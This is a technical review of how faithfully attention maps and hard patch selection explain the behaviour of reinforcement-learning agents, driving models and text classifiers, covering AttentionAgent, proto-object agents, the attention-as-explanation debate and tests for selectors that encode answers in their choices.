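A feature's receptive field is the area of the image that affects it. In the standard Atari network, the image is 84 by 84 pixels, and the first layer's filters cover 8 by 8 pixels and move in steps of 4. Each filter in the second layer combines 4 by 4 neighbouring results from the first, so it covers 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels in each direction. The second layer's results are 8 pixels apart, and each filter in the third layer combines 3 by 3 of them, so it covers 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels in each direction.

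The final grid has only 7 by 7 locations, but each depends on a block of 36 by 36 pixels, almost a fifth of the image. The blocks overlap so much that a pixel in the middle of the screen can affect 25 of the 49 locations.

Many attention maps don't account for this. They stretch the small grid to the size of the image, so each location appears as a square of 12 by 12 pixels, a ninth of the area it depends on. A location at the left edge would appear over pixel columns 0 to 11, although the ball that made it important might be in column 30. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) gives a formula for this displacement, which is as much as 24 pixels over the whole stack of layers.

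They also describe a "one-to-many problem", in which several overlapping windows pick up the same object. This makes the dark parts of a map hard to interpret as well, because the location directly over the ball may have a low weight while information about the ball reaches the controller through a neighbouring location.

The agent of Mott and colleagues has the same problem. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix also give receptive fields of 36 by 36 pixels, and the ConvLSTM's memory brings in a wider area from earlier frames. Their test of removing the low weights cannot rule out this problem, because it removes locations from the grid after the vision core has mixed the pixels.

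Nikulin and colleagues deal with the problem by drawing the full receptive field of every location, with brightness that depends on the location's weight. This is more accurate than stretching the grid, but it also makes the Sparse maps coarse. When they moved the attention module to just after the first layer, where receptive fields are only 8 pixels wide, the scores held up but the maps became less coherent.

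Pham and Cangelosi change the layers before the attention module instead. Their filters move by their full width at each step, so the windows do not overlap and each attention weight corresponds to a separate block of pixels. They add overlapping filters after the attention module because these help a network learn. AttentionAgent and Pinto's later agent, which selects coherent image regions called proto-objects, avoid the problem by selecting before any convolutional layers.

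### An information limit in a driving model

Another approach is to limit how much information gets through and let training decide what to keep. The usual starting point is the information bottleneck principle, which *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) writes as:

maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)

X is the input, Z is the network's internal summary of it, and Y is the output the network must produce, such as an action. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The summary should therefore reveal a lot about the right output and little else about the input, and β sets how strict the limit is. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that these quantities are infeasible to calculate exactly for inputs as large as images, so researchers use approximations.

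*Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) applied the idea to ChauffeurNet, a driving model that learns from about 60 days of recorded human driving. The model takes an overhead drawing of the surroundings, with separate layers for features such as lanes, traffic lights and other road users, and predicts the car's next positions. Kim and Bansal first added ordinary soft attention, but the predictions got worse and the attention maps highlighted almost everything that might have been relevant.

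Their own design weights the features on a 50 by 50 grid and then squeezes the grid into a single list of numbers, z:

z = Σ g([a_i ; v_i])

Here a_i is the weighted feature at location i, v_i encodes its position, and g is a small network. This sum is the only limit on information. Kim and Bansal trained the model with ChauffeurNet's usual objectives, such as matching the human driver and avoiding collisions, without a mutual-information term. The design is therefore an architectural bottleneck, but nobody set or measured how much information passes through it.

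They did measure how concentrated the attention is, using its entropy, −Σ α_i log α_i, where α_i is the weight at location i. The entropy is 0 if one location has all the weight and about 7.8 if all 2,500 have equal weight. The new maps were much sparser than those of ordinary attention, with most weights close to zero, and the predicted positions were slightly more accurate than those of the original ChauffeurNet. Including the position codes v_i made the maps even sparser but the predictions slightly less accurate.

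These maps don't fully show how the road layout affects the driving. When all the input had to go through the bottleneck, either the attention spread out or the driving got worse, so Kim and Bansal gave the motion planner direct access to the road layout. A stretch of road that is dark on the map may therefore still affect the steering. The maps are more informative about other vehicles and traffic lights, which have to pass through z. When Kim and Bansal removed the vehicles ahead from one scene, attention moved to a stop sign, and when they turned red lights green in another, it moved to the vehicles ahead.

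In some scenes, the map showed little attention to oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal say that either the driving model had overlooked those lanes or the attention failed to explain its behavior. A strict bottleneck should rule out the second possibility, but this model's bottleneck cannot, because of the direct route and the wide receptive fields.

Later robot studies found mixed effects of information limits on performance, and how the limit is imposed seems to matter more than having one. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) added an information-bottleneck objective to four kinds of policy and tested them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Average success rose for all four, in one case from 48.2% to 53.8%. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, a common approximation of the information-bottleneck objective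 lowered success on LIBERO. A fixed limit on the number of visual summaries, which the policy allocates according to its instructions, raised success from 83.2% to 97.0%.

### Attention to named quantities and past moments

Bramlage and Cortese's Atari agent applies soft self-attention to quantities such as the ball's horizontal position, taken from the game over the last four time steps, instead of to image regions. Every input has a name, so a map of the weights is easy to label. In Pong, for example, one head combined the vertical positions of the player, the opponent and the ball. However, the agent has two attention modules in a row, and the second receives weighted combinations from the first rather than separate named quantities.

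Bramlage and Cortese also used attention as a memory. A second agent walked a figure of eight through a small maze, where the reward appeared at one of two places. The agent saw only the cells around it, and its attention covered the last 32 steps. All four attention heads highlighted the moment it last saw a reward, which suggests that the agent simply remembered that reward and worked out its next move from it.

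They tested this by keeping the reward memories and replacing all the others with random ones. The trained agent could no longer solve the maze. The simple explanation, which would have seemed adequate without this test, was therefore incomplete. The agent did use the brightest part of the map, but it also needed memories of where it had been, some of which only two of the heads had highlighted.

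### Attention that a person can correct

Recent robotics papers often include attention maps but differ in what they claim the maps show. *IronMan* (2026) presents maps that concentrate on the gripper and the object, and offers them as qualitative evidence that its information limit works. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) states that its heatmaps are not meant to identify causes.

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) makes a more testable claim about simulated driving, that attention can show whether a reward has taught an agent to monitor the right things. It compared agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. In 16 of 26 suitable scenarios, the agent penalized for getting too close to others gave them on average 151% more attention during safe periods than an agent with a minimal reward. Attention seems to reflect the reward, but the comparison does not show that the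 extra attention changed how the agent drove.

In *GuidedAttention*, Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) tested their claim by changing the attention itself. Their robot policy marks a few keypoints in the camera image, such as the end of a cable and the base of a pole, and uses them to choose its movements. It learns from demonstrations in which a person clicked on the right points in the first frame and software tracked them from there. When the robot is working, a person can see its chosen keypoints and correct them once, at the start.

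They tested this on three simulated tasks: passing a cable between two poles, placing a ring over a pole and scooping up particles. Some tests put the target object in unfamiliar positions or covered the table with colourful squares. There, correcting the keypoints raised the success rate by about 15 to 30 percentage points compared with the same policy working alone. This is stronger evidence than a convincing picture, because moving the keypoints changed the robot's behaviour for the better.

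The policy may still use more than the points. In the standard version, each point comes with a longer list of numbers the network calculates from the whole image, and these may contain other information. Murooka and colleagues also tested a version that passes on only the coordinates, much as AttentionAgent does, and corrections helped in that version too.

The table compares the designs. Its last column shows what a viewer could miss by looking only at the highlighted regions.

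| Design | What it selects | Hard or soft | Before or after image processing | Training | What still reaches the controller from unselected regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionAgent | 10 of 529 patches | Hard | Before | Evolution, from reward | Nothing directly, though they affect the ranking |
| Mott and colleagues | Four weighted sums over 540 locations | Soft | After | Gradient descent, from reward | Small contributions, and content mixed into selected features |
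| Nikulin and colleagues (Sparse) | Weights for 49 locations | Soft | After | Gradient descent, from reward | Features with lower weights, and content mixed into selected features |
| Pham and Cangelosi | Weights for separate blocks | Soft | After non-overlapping layers only | Gradient descent, from reward | Small contributions |
| Kim and Bansal | Weights for 2,500 locations, summed | Soft | After | Gradient descent, from recorded driving | Small contributions, mixed content, and the road layout by a separate route |
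| Bramlage and Cortese (Atari) | Named game quantities | Soft | No image | Gradient descent, from reward | Small contributions from other quantities |
| Murooka and colleagues | A fixed number of keypoints | Hard if only coordinates pass | After | Gradient descent, from demonstrations with marked points | Possibly information in the keypoint features, or only an effect on the coordinates |

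## What the selected regions show about a policy, and what they hide

A picture of AttentionAgent's ten selected patches doesn't show why those patches scored highest or how the controller uses their positions. Viewers have to guess, and their guesses can be badly wrong. One agent drove much of the way round its track without ever selecting a piece of road, and another survived in Doom while ignoring the fireballs.

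### Road edges, fireballs and a portrait

In CarRacing, Tang and colleagues noticed that the patches along the road lie mostly on its left edge. They attribute this to the car always driving counter-clockwise around a closed track, which makes it turn left more than right.

The explanation is plausible, but the ranking has no information about a patch's position on the screen, so it cannot favour the left side directly. It probably relies on the order of the colours. A patch on the left edge of the road has grass on its left and road on its right, and a patch on the right edge has the reverse. If so, the agent has learned a colour pattern that usually marks the inside of the next bend but would mark the outside on a right-hand bend.

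In DoomTakeCover, the agent selects patches on fireballs and monsters, and also on the wall when it gets close to a corner of the room. It then changes how it dodges instead of getting stuck. Other patches lie on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses these patches as fixed points for estimating its distance to the fireballs.

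The controller has no obvious need for an anchor. The panel never moves, so a patch on the portrait sends the same two numbers in every frame, and the controller could store a fixed reference point in its own weights instead. The pictures are also consistent with these patches being filler. The agent has to pass ten positions to the controller even when only two fireballs are in the air, and a position that never changes may disturb the controller less than most.

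Ruiz-Serra, White and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Self-Attention Based Visual Navigation in the Real World*, found similar patches but interpreted them the opposite way. They trained agents with AttentionAgent's design in three-dimensional mazes, where an agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and 10 for reaching the goal. Some agents received only colour images, and others also received the distance to each point in the scene. The agents given distances selected apples, floor and the vertical edges of corners, a selection the researchers call more "human-like". The colour-only agents more often selected the boundary between floor and wall, the patterns on the walls and the score panel at the bottom of the screen.

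Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the wall patterns and the panel as distractions. The other paper describes a fixed panel as an anchor, and neither paper includes a test that could distinguish an anchor from a distraction.

The researchers also ran the trained rankings on real photographs and found that the selected patches covered useful features. The agents had trained with 5 or 10 patches, but the researchers later raised the number, so some of these pictures show as many as 80. No controller acted on the photographs, so the pictures show which patches rank highest in a new kind of image, but not what any policy would do there.

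### Which patches score high

Individual frames are easy to cherry-pick, so Tang and colleagues also looked at the ranking over 20 test episodes of each game. They plotted a histogram of the vote totals in the top 5% and sampled patches from different parts of the range.

| Vote total | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Red and white markers at bends | Fire |
| Around the 5% cut-off | Road borders | Wall texture |
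| Close to zero | Open grass | Patches with little detail |

The histograms looked much the same from episode to episode, even though the game generates each episode at random. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent behaves consistently. They also conclude that it has learned "what" to select as well as "where".

This is true of the ranking almost by design, since the ranking compares only the pixels inside the patches. The histograms also show which patch contents score high, but not which property of those contents matters. Tang and colleagues describe the highest-scoring CarRacing patches in their longer web version as places near the car, which may be as accurate as describing the same patches by their contents.

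The controller, in contrast, never receives information about what the selected regions contain. If the vote selected a red object that isn't a kerb marker, the controller would receive its position in the same form as any other.

The histograms also include patches whose positions the controller doesn't receive. The top 5% of 529 patches is about 26 per frame, but the controller receives only ten positions, so a patch near the 5% cut-off is typically not among those selected, although the number of strong patches varies between frames. The histograms are therefore better evidence of how the agent ranks patches than of what the controller receives.

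### Driving without selecting the road

Tang and colleagues then replaced the grass in CarRacing with random coloured noise, leaving the road plain grey. The agent trained on the normal game scored −58 ± 12 in this version, which means it hardly drove at all. They also trained new agents from scratch in the noisy version, varying the number of selected patches, K.

| K | Score in the noisy game |
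|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

These scores are far below the 900 needed to solve the game, but the car still covers much of the track. If an episode runs for its full 1,000 steps, a score of 452 means the car visited about 55% of the track tiles, and a score of 660 means it visited about 76%.

Surprisingly, the agents in the pictures selected only noise and never the road. Tang and colleagues had thought that a smaller K might force the patches onto the road, but even with K = 5 the patches stayed on the noise. Anyone looking at these frames would probably conclude that the agents had failed to find the road.

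Tang and colleagues suggest in the web version that the controller had learned to avoid the selected locations. The following account of how this could work is an inference, since they did not examine what the controller calculates:

1. Patches of noise always beat patches of plain road, so every position that reaches the controller is off the road.
2. During training, the controller adapts to this and comes to treat each position as a place to keep away from.
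3. The gaps between the positions then indicate where the road could be. If the positions cover the left and the top of the frame but leave a band free from the bottom centre to the upper right, the road probably bends right.
4. A single frame leaves many accidental gaps, but the controller has memory and can combine several frames.

A chart of ship sightings reveals a coastline in much the same way, although no ship was ever on land.

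The scores fit this account, because more positions would outline the road more accurately. But the paper gives only one score for each K, so some of the increase may be due to luck in training. It also gives no score for a car that ignores its input and steers gently left, though such a car would earn some reward on these tracks. It is unclear why the ranking never came to select the road. One possibility is the problem Pinto describes, in which the controller adapts to an early way of selecting patches and the search then rejects any other.

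Judging such pictures by eye would lead to the wrong conclusion. Pham and Cangelosi note that interpretability has no standard benchmark, and they rely on how clear and accurate their attention maps look. They call some of the maps from Mott and colleagues' Atari agent random and uninterpretable. The noise-trained agent's patches would also look uninterpretable, yet they show exactly which positions its controller received.

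### When the selection itself is the message

Research on image classification has shown how much information the choice of pixels can carry, apart from what the pixels contain. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studies methods that train two networks together. A selector chooses a few pixels from an image, and a predictor classifies the image with all the other pixels hidden.

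One such method, L2X, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. No single pixel contains enough information for that. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the class in its choice of pixel, for example one location for a 3 and another for a 7, and the predictor had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that one pixel is enough for such a code if the image fully determines its class and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

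AttentionAgent also trains its selection and its controller together. Its controller depends more on which regions are selected than L2X's predictor does, because it receives only their positions. Ten ranked positions out of 529 can carry about 90 bits per frame. With only 1,184 parameters, AttentionAgent's ranking is probably too simple to compute the steering and encode it in those positions. But a selected position can still mean something other than "this patch matters", as is likely with the noise-trained agents.

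Jethani and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that a selection can omit the input that determined it. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart damage. If its level is abnormal, images of the heart are the most useful evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the right image and then leave the level out, so someone reading the list of selected inputs would not learn that troponin mattered. In AttentionAgent, patches that vote but are not selected can also influence the selection without appearing in it.

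*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes a method to rule out both problems. It selects inputs over several rounds, bases each choice only on the values of inputs already selected, and never reverses a choice. The paper proves that a selection made this way cannot encode anything about the inputs left out. That guarantee does not apply to AttentionAgent, which compares all 529 patches before choosing any. But an agent that selected inputs this way might miss a new fireball until it happened to select that part of the screen.

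### Selecting whole regions

Square patches cut across objects, which makes them awkward to interpret. Pinto's agent selects proto-objects instead, which may or may not turn out to be real objects. It processes each frame in five steps:

1. A small learned layer mixes the three colour values of each pixel and adds the result to the original colours.
2. The agent rounds each colour value to one of two levels, which leaves at most eight colours in the image.
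3. Touching pixels of the same colour form a region. The agent drops regions that are only one pixel wide or tall.
4. It describes each region with 11 numbers. Three give the colour and two the centre. The others give the region's area, the width, height, area and proportions of the smallest box around it, and how the box's area compares with the region's.
5. The regions vote as AttentionAgent's patches do, with two small additional layers that let the ranking favour middling values such as grey. The controller receives only the coordinates of the winning region's centre.

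This version has 1,406 parameters, 62% fewer than AttentionAgent. Its ranking can also use position, because the 11 numbers include the region's centre. For example, it could learn to select the rightmost region of a certain colour, which AttentionAgent's ranking cannot do directly.

Pinto compared it with AttentionAgent retrained on the same reduced budget. The table gives average scores over 400 test episodes, with 95% confidence intervals.

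| | AttentionAgent, retrained | One region | Ten regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3,667 | 1,406 | 2,671 |
| CarRacing score | 889 ± 6 | 910 ± 1 | not given |
| DoomTakeCover score | 959 ± 59 | 931 ± 57 | 1193 ± 75 |
| CarRacing training | 97 hours | 36.5 hours | not given |
| DoomTakeCover training | 85.5 hours | 33 hours | 55 hours |

In CarRacing, the one-region agent scored higher, by far more than chance variation between test episodes could explain. The picture of its selection is also much simpler, because a frame contained about 13 regions on average, compared with 529 patches.

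The road usually divides the grass in the frame into two parts, and the agent selected the smaller one. Pinto explains that this part usually lies in the direction the car must turn. The agent was already selecting it after 100 generations of training, and continued to do so as the way it divided the image kept changing. This makes the account of the noise-trained agents more believable, because it shows that a single position off the road can be enough to drive well.

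The picture may still leave out something that affects the choice. Pinto suggests that the red kerb markings help by voting for the grass next to them. If so, the kerbs influence the steering even though the picture shows only the grass as selected.

### A Doom player that ignores fireballs

The one-region agent in DoomTakeCover had an even less expected strategy, selecting the rightmost monster and moving left and right in a steady rhythm. Fireballs could not affect which region it selected, because colour rounding had already merged them into their surroundings. The strategy works because the monsters aim at the agent's position when they shoot, so an agent that keeps moving has usually left by the time the fireball arrives.

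This agent and the retrained AttentionAgent scored similarly, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.414). Pinto therefore suspects that AttentionAgent's controller may also rely on regular movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates, even though many of its patches lie on the fireballs. If so, the most natural reading of the published pictures, that the agent watches the fireballs and dodges them, would be wrong.

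Similar scores are weak evidence for this suspicion, reasonable as it is, because two quite different strategies can keep a player alive equally long. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that AttentionAgent could be about 110 points better or 50 points worse. The retrained version may not play like the original, which trained for much longer and scored 1125.

The ten-region agent gives some reason to think that fireballs are worth reacting to, because it scored significantly higher than the retrained AttentionAgent and seemed to Pinto more responsive to fireballs. Pinto attributes the one-region agent's weaker result to its single region, which makes it hard for the controller to track several things at once. However, the ten-region agent also had longer keys and queries and a different first layer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of regions.

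The ten-region agent's pictures would probably also be less informative. Pinto reports an average of about 11 regions per frame in DoomTakeCover. If the ten-region agent divides its frames similarly, it selects nearly everything on the screen, and only the order of the regions distinguishes them.

### From positions to actions

Knowing where a CarRacing agent looks explains little about its policy by itself. Tang and colleagues' original agent selects road edges, their noise-trained agents select the area beside the road, and Pinto's agent selects a stretch of grass. These regions look almost nothing alike, but a controller can use any of them to work out where the road goes.

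Selected regions show exactly where a policy gets its information only if selection comes before any other processing. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* adds a layer before AttentionAgent's selection step. This layer divides the frame into 256 patches and produces 1,024 codes, each of which combines information from all the patches. The agent then selects ten of these codes, which no longer correspond to particular squares of the image. The paper instead shows which patches have the most weight in the added layer, and these again lie on the edges of the road. But attention in this layer is soft, so the other patches also contribute to the codes.

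The selected regions partly show what the agent recognises in them. Samples from many frames can show that the agent tends to select kerb markers or small areas of grass, but not which of their properties affect the ranking. Those properties are somewhat easier to identify for the proto-object agent, because its ranking uses 11 named quantities instead of 147 colour values. A researcher could change a region's area or colour on its own and see whether the agent still selects it.

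The selected regions show very little about how the agent turns positions into actions, and making the selection simpler does not help. The controller, which performs this step, holds about 68% of AttentionAgent's parameters and about 95% of the one-region agent's. The one-region agent's controller also has to rely more on its memory, because it receives only two coordinates per frame. A plot of steering against those coordinates would hold for only one state of the memory, which consists of 32 numbers.

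The agent's behaviour in a changed scene depends on both the ranking and the controller. Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one in CarRacing and altered the blue component of its colour. The selected patches moved to the false lane, and the car crossed over and drove along it. Someone who had watched the agent on ordinary tracks could have correctly concluded that it follows road edges, but could not have predicted which road it would follow.

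## Whether attention and selection are faithful explanations

Researchers first argued about the faithfulness of attention maps in language processing, where the maps highlight words in a text. They were debating soft attention, but several of the objections also apply to agents that make a hard selection. Hard selection keeps the content of unselected regions away from the controller, but the choice of regions can itself carry information.

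### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined models that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of these models, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) turns the words into lists of numbers, one list h_t for each word. Attention gives each word a weight α_t, and the weights add up to 1. For a yes-or-no classification, the model's answer is:

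ŷ = σ(θ · Σ α_t h_t)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing them should change the answer.

To check agreement, they removed each word in turn and recorded how much the output changed. They also calculated gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change in each word's input. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with word removal. For posts about baseball and hockey, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14.

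When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and the gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspect that the BiLSTM lowers agreement because it lets every word influence every hidden state h_t. A high weight on the word "waste" is then a high weight on a mixture that may include the whole review. Image features with large receptive fields have the same problem.

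They also changed the attention weights directly, without changing the rest of the model. In one test, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. In another, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the model gave the same answer. They found such weights for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the answer, probably because a few words in these records are decisive.

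The formula helps explain why alternatives are so common. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, so 178 weights can vary freely, and keeping the answer the same imposes only one condition on them. Alternatives are hard to find only when very few of the h_t contain the evidence.

### Could a trained model have such weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with other measures convincing. They objected to the alternative attention weights, which Jain and Wallace had searched for separately for each text, without a trained model that would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

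They proposed four tests and ran them on classification tasks with two possible answers:

1. They gave all words equal weight. If the model does just as well, its attention weights are not worth explaining. In sorting news articles into world and business news, for example, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones.
2. They repeated the training from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short sentences from film reviews they varied little, but for patients without diabetes they varied a lot.
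3. They gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights help this model, they must mark words that are informative in themselves.
4. They trained an adversary, a complete model rewarded for matching the original's predictions while using different weights.

The adversary's training minimises this quantity for each text:

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

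TVD measures how far the adversary's prediction ŷ_a is from the original model's ŷ_b, and KL measures how far apart the two models' attention weights are. λ sets how strongly training favours attention weights that differ from the original's. The table gives F1 scores, with λ = 0.001 for the adversary.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
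| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| BiLSTM, adversary | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple model on every task, while the adversary's weights made it much worse on the film sentences and reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter.

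That seems right, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original, though their weights differed by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The simple model performed poorly with the adversary's weights. The adversary probably did well because its h_t already contain information from the rest of the review, so it hardly matters which ones get the weight. This supports Jain and Wallace's worry about mixing, even though the experiment came from their critics.

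Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention is an explanation depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful, and that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants a faithful one.

### The dispute since 2019

Some researchers responded by changing the attention mechanism. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts, including sparser weights, extra training objectives for individual words, and analyses that account for both the weights and the size of the numbers they multiply. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about whether attention is faithful when saliency methods already exist.

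*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, claim that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it is necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. If this holds up, it supports using a processed version of the weights as an explanation, rather than the raw map that most papers print.

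More recent work has not settled whether attention is faithful. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) is about plausibility, which does not establish faithfulness. In 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still treated measuring faithfulness as an open problem, and the developers of the robot policy SLIM-0.5B warned against reading its heatmaps as evidence of causes. For soft attention, it seems sensible to treat a map as a suggestion of what a model may have used, and then test it on that particular model.

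### Which objections apply to hard attention

Jain and Wallace themselves thought hard attention promising because the inputs it selects are "by construction responsible for model output". That is slightly too strong, because hard selection guarantees only that the model did not use the content of the inputs it left out. The model may not have used all the inputs it selected.

The objection about mixing applies to agents that select after image processing, such as Murooka and colleagues' robot, but not to AttentionAgent, which selects raw patches before any other layer has combined them.

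Attention can also disagree with other measures of importance in AttentionAgent. In the published pictures, whiter patches have more votes, but the controller never receives the vote totals. Its own weights determine how much each position matters, so the whitest patch may have almost no effect on the steering.

Here too, different selections can lead to the same action. In DoomTakeCover, the controller uses its memory and the twenty coordinates of ten selected patches to choose one of three actions, so many selections must lead to the same one. The actual selection may still explain the action, but the picture alone is not enough to conclude that the agent moved left because of those ten patches.

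Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test is also relevant, because a controller may not need the selection at all. Pinto suspects, for example, that AttentionAgent survives in Doom by moving rhythmically. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to artificial weights also applies to tests of such agents. The selection and the controller learned together, so a controller given positions it would never normally receive may fail just because they are unfamiliar.

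### What hard selection guarantees

AttentionAgent's decision has two steps. Writing x_t for the frame at time t, S for the selection, C for the controller and m_t for its memory:

p_t = S(x_t)

(a_t, m_t) = C(p_t, m_{t−1})

The controller receives only the ordered list of positions p_t from the frame. If two frames give the same list and the memory is the same, the action a_t must be the same, however else the frames differ. The memory contains only what the controller derived from earlier lists, so two whole episodes with the same lists would also have the same actions, which no map of soft attention weights can guarantee.

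The content of an unselected patch therefore cannot reach the controller directly, but it can do so indirectly, through the ranking. The patch's votes still count, and it also takes votes that would otherwise go to other patches. Because it takes more votes from some patches than from others, it can change their order without being in the top ten.

### How much a selection can say

The number of possible selections limits how much information can pass through this gap. There are 529 options for first place, 528 for second and so on down to 520 for tenth. An ordered selection can therefore take 529 × 528 × … × 520 forms, or about 1.6 × 10²⁷. The information in a choice, measured in bits, is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options:

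log₂(529 × 528 × … × 520) ≈ 90.3 bits

If the order is ignored, each set of ten patches counts once instead of 10! = 3,628,800 times. This removes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits and leaves about 69.

Specifying one of DoomTakeCover's three actions takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so a single selection could in principle specify the actions for more than 50 steps in advance, and its order alone could specify 13. In CarRacing, where the actions are continuous, setting steering, acceleration and braking to one of 256 levels each would take 24 bits. The bottleneck can carry much less information than the image contains (about 221,000 bits at 8 bits per colour value), but much more than a decision requires.

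These figures are upper limits, and the real amounts are surely much smaller, because successive frames look alike, neighbouring patches overlap, and the ranking has too few parameters to produce most of the possible selections on demand. Still, the calculation shows that the size of the bottleneck alone cannot rule out a hidden message. Any assurance that there isn't one has to come from the simplicity of the ranking or from tests.

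The problem remains even when an agent passes on only one region. Pinto's one-region agent chooses among about 11 regions in DoomTakeCover, so its choice can carry about 3.5 bits, more than is needed to specify one action. The coordinates of the region's centre can carry more information, since they change with the region's shape.

### Selectors that put the answer in the choice

Jethani and colleagues showed that selectors trained to explain image classifiers can encode the prediction in their choice of pixels, which allowed one method to recognise digits from a single pixel. The same could happen with text. Suppose a selector passes one word of a film review to a predictor, which classifies the review as positive or negative. Every review is either "The plot was dull" or "The plot was superb". A faithful selector would pass on the last word. A selector trained together with the predictor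 could instead learn to pass on "The" for positive reviews and "was" for negative ones. The predictor would always be right, but the explanation would present "The" or "was" as the basis for its prediction, even though both words appear in every review.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this problem generally, in terms of conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which inputs it selected helps to predict the answer even when the values of those inputs are already known. In the example, the word "was" appears in every review, so its value doesn't help to predict the answer, but the selector's choice of it does. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model, so the problem is not limited to small selector networks.

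Jethani and colleagues had earlier proposed EVAL-X, a way to detect encoding. It trains a separate evaluator on inputs in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden, whatever the image shows. The pattern of hidden pixels then contains no information about the answer, so the evaluator has to learn from the visible values and cannot learn the selector's code. An older method, ROAR, retrains the evaluator on the selected inputs, and Jethani and colleagues point out that such an evaluator can learn the code.

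On handwritten digits, the accuracy of the one-pixel method L2X fell from 96.0% with its own predictor to 11.4% with EVAL-X, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy of another method, INVASE, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, a selector whose predictor learns from random selections and so cannot adapt to the selector. Its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

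They also tested whether the methods omit inputs that determine the selection, using artificial data in which one input determines which of two formulas produces the answer. REAL-X selected that input every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. A small drawback is that REAL-X selected more irrelevant inputs than INVASE did.

EVAL-X would not work on AttentionAgent, because an evaluator trained on the positions of random patches would learn nothing about the frame. AttentionAgent encodes by design, in the sense that its controller receives no pixel values and gets all its information about the frame's content from which patches are selected.

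This is harmless if the ranking selects a patch because it contains a kerb, since the picture then shows the viewer what the position stands for, but it is misleading if the ranking selects a piece of wall because there is a fireball somewhere else. So it is useful to ask whether an agent like this makes its selection based on anything outside the selected patches.

### Four tests for a selective agent

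An experimenter can investigate this question, and whether the controller uses the positions, by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the agent.

| Test | If nothing changes | If something changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the unselected regions and recompute the selection | The selected patches probably won on their own content | Content outside the picture helps to determine the selection |
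| Permute the order of the selected patches | The controller makes no use of the ranking | The ranking carries information that a picture without it leaves out |
| Freeze or scramble their coordinates | The controller acts from memory or a fixed rhythm | The controller uses the positions, or the new ones confuse it |
| Move a selected object in the scene | The agent selects the object without using it, at least in that frame | The agent responds to where the object is |

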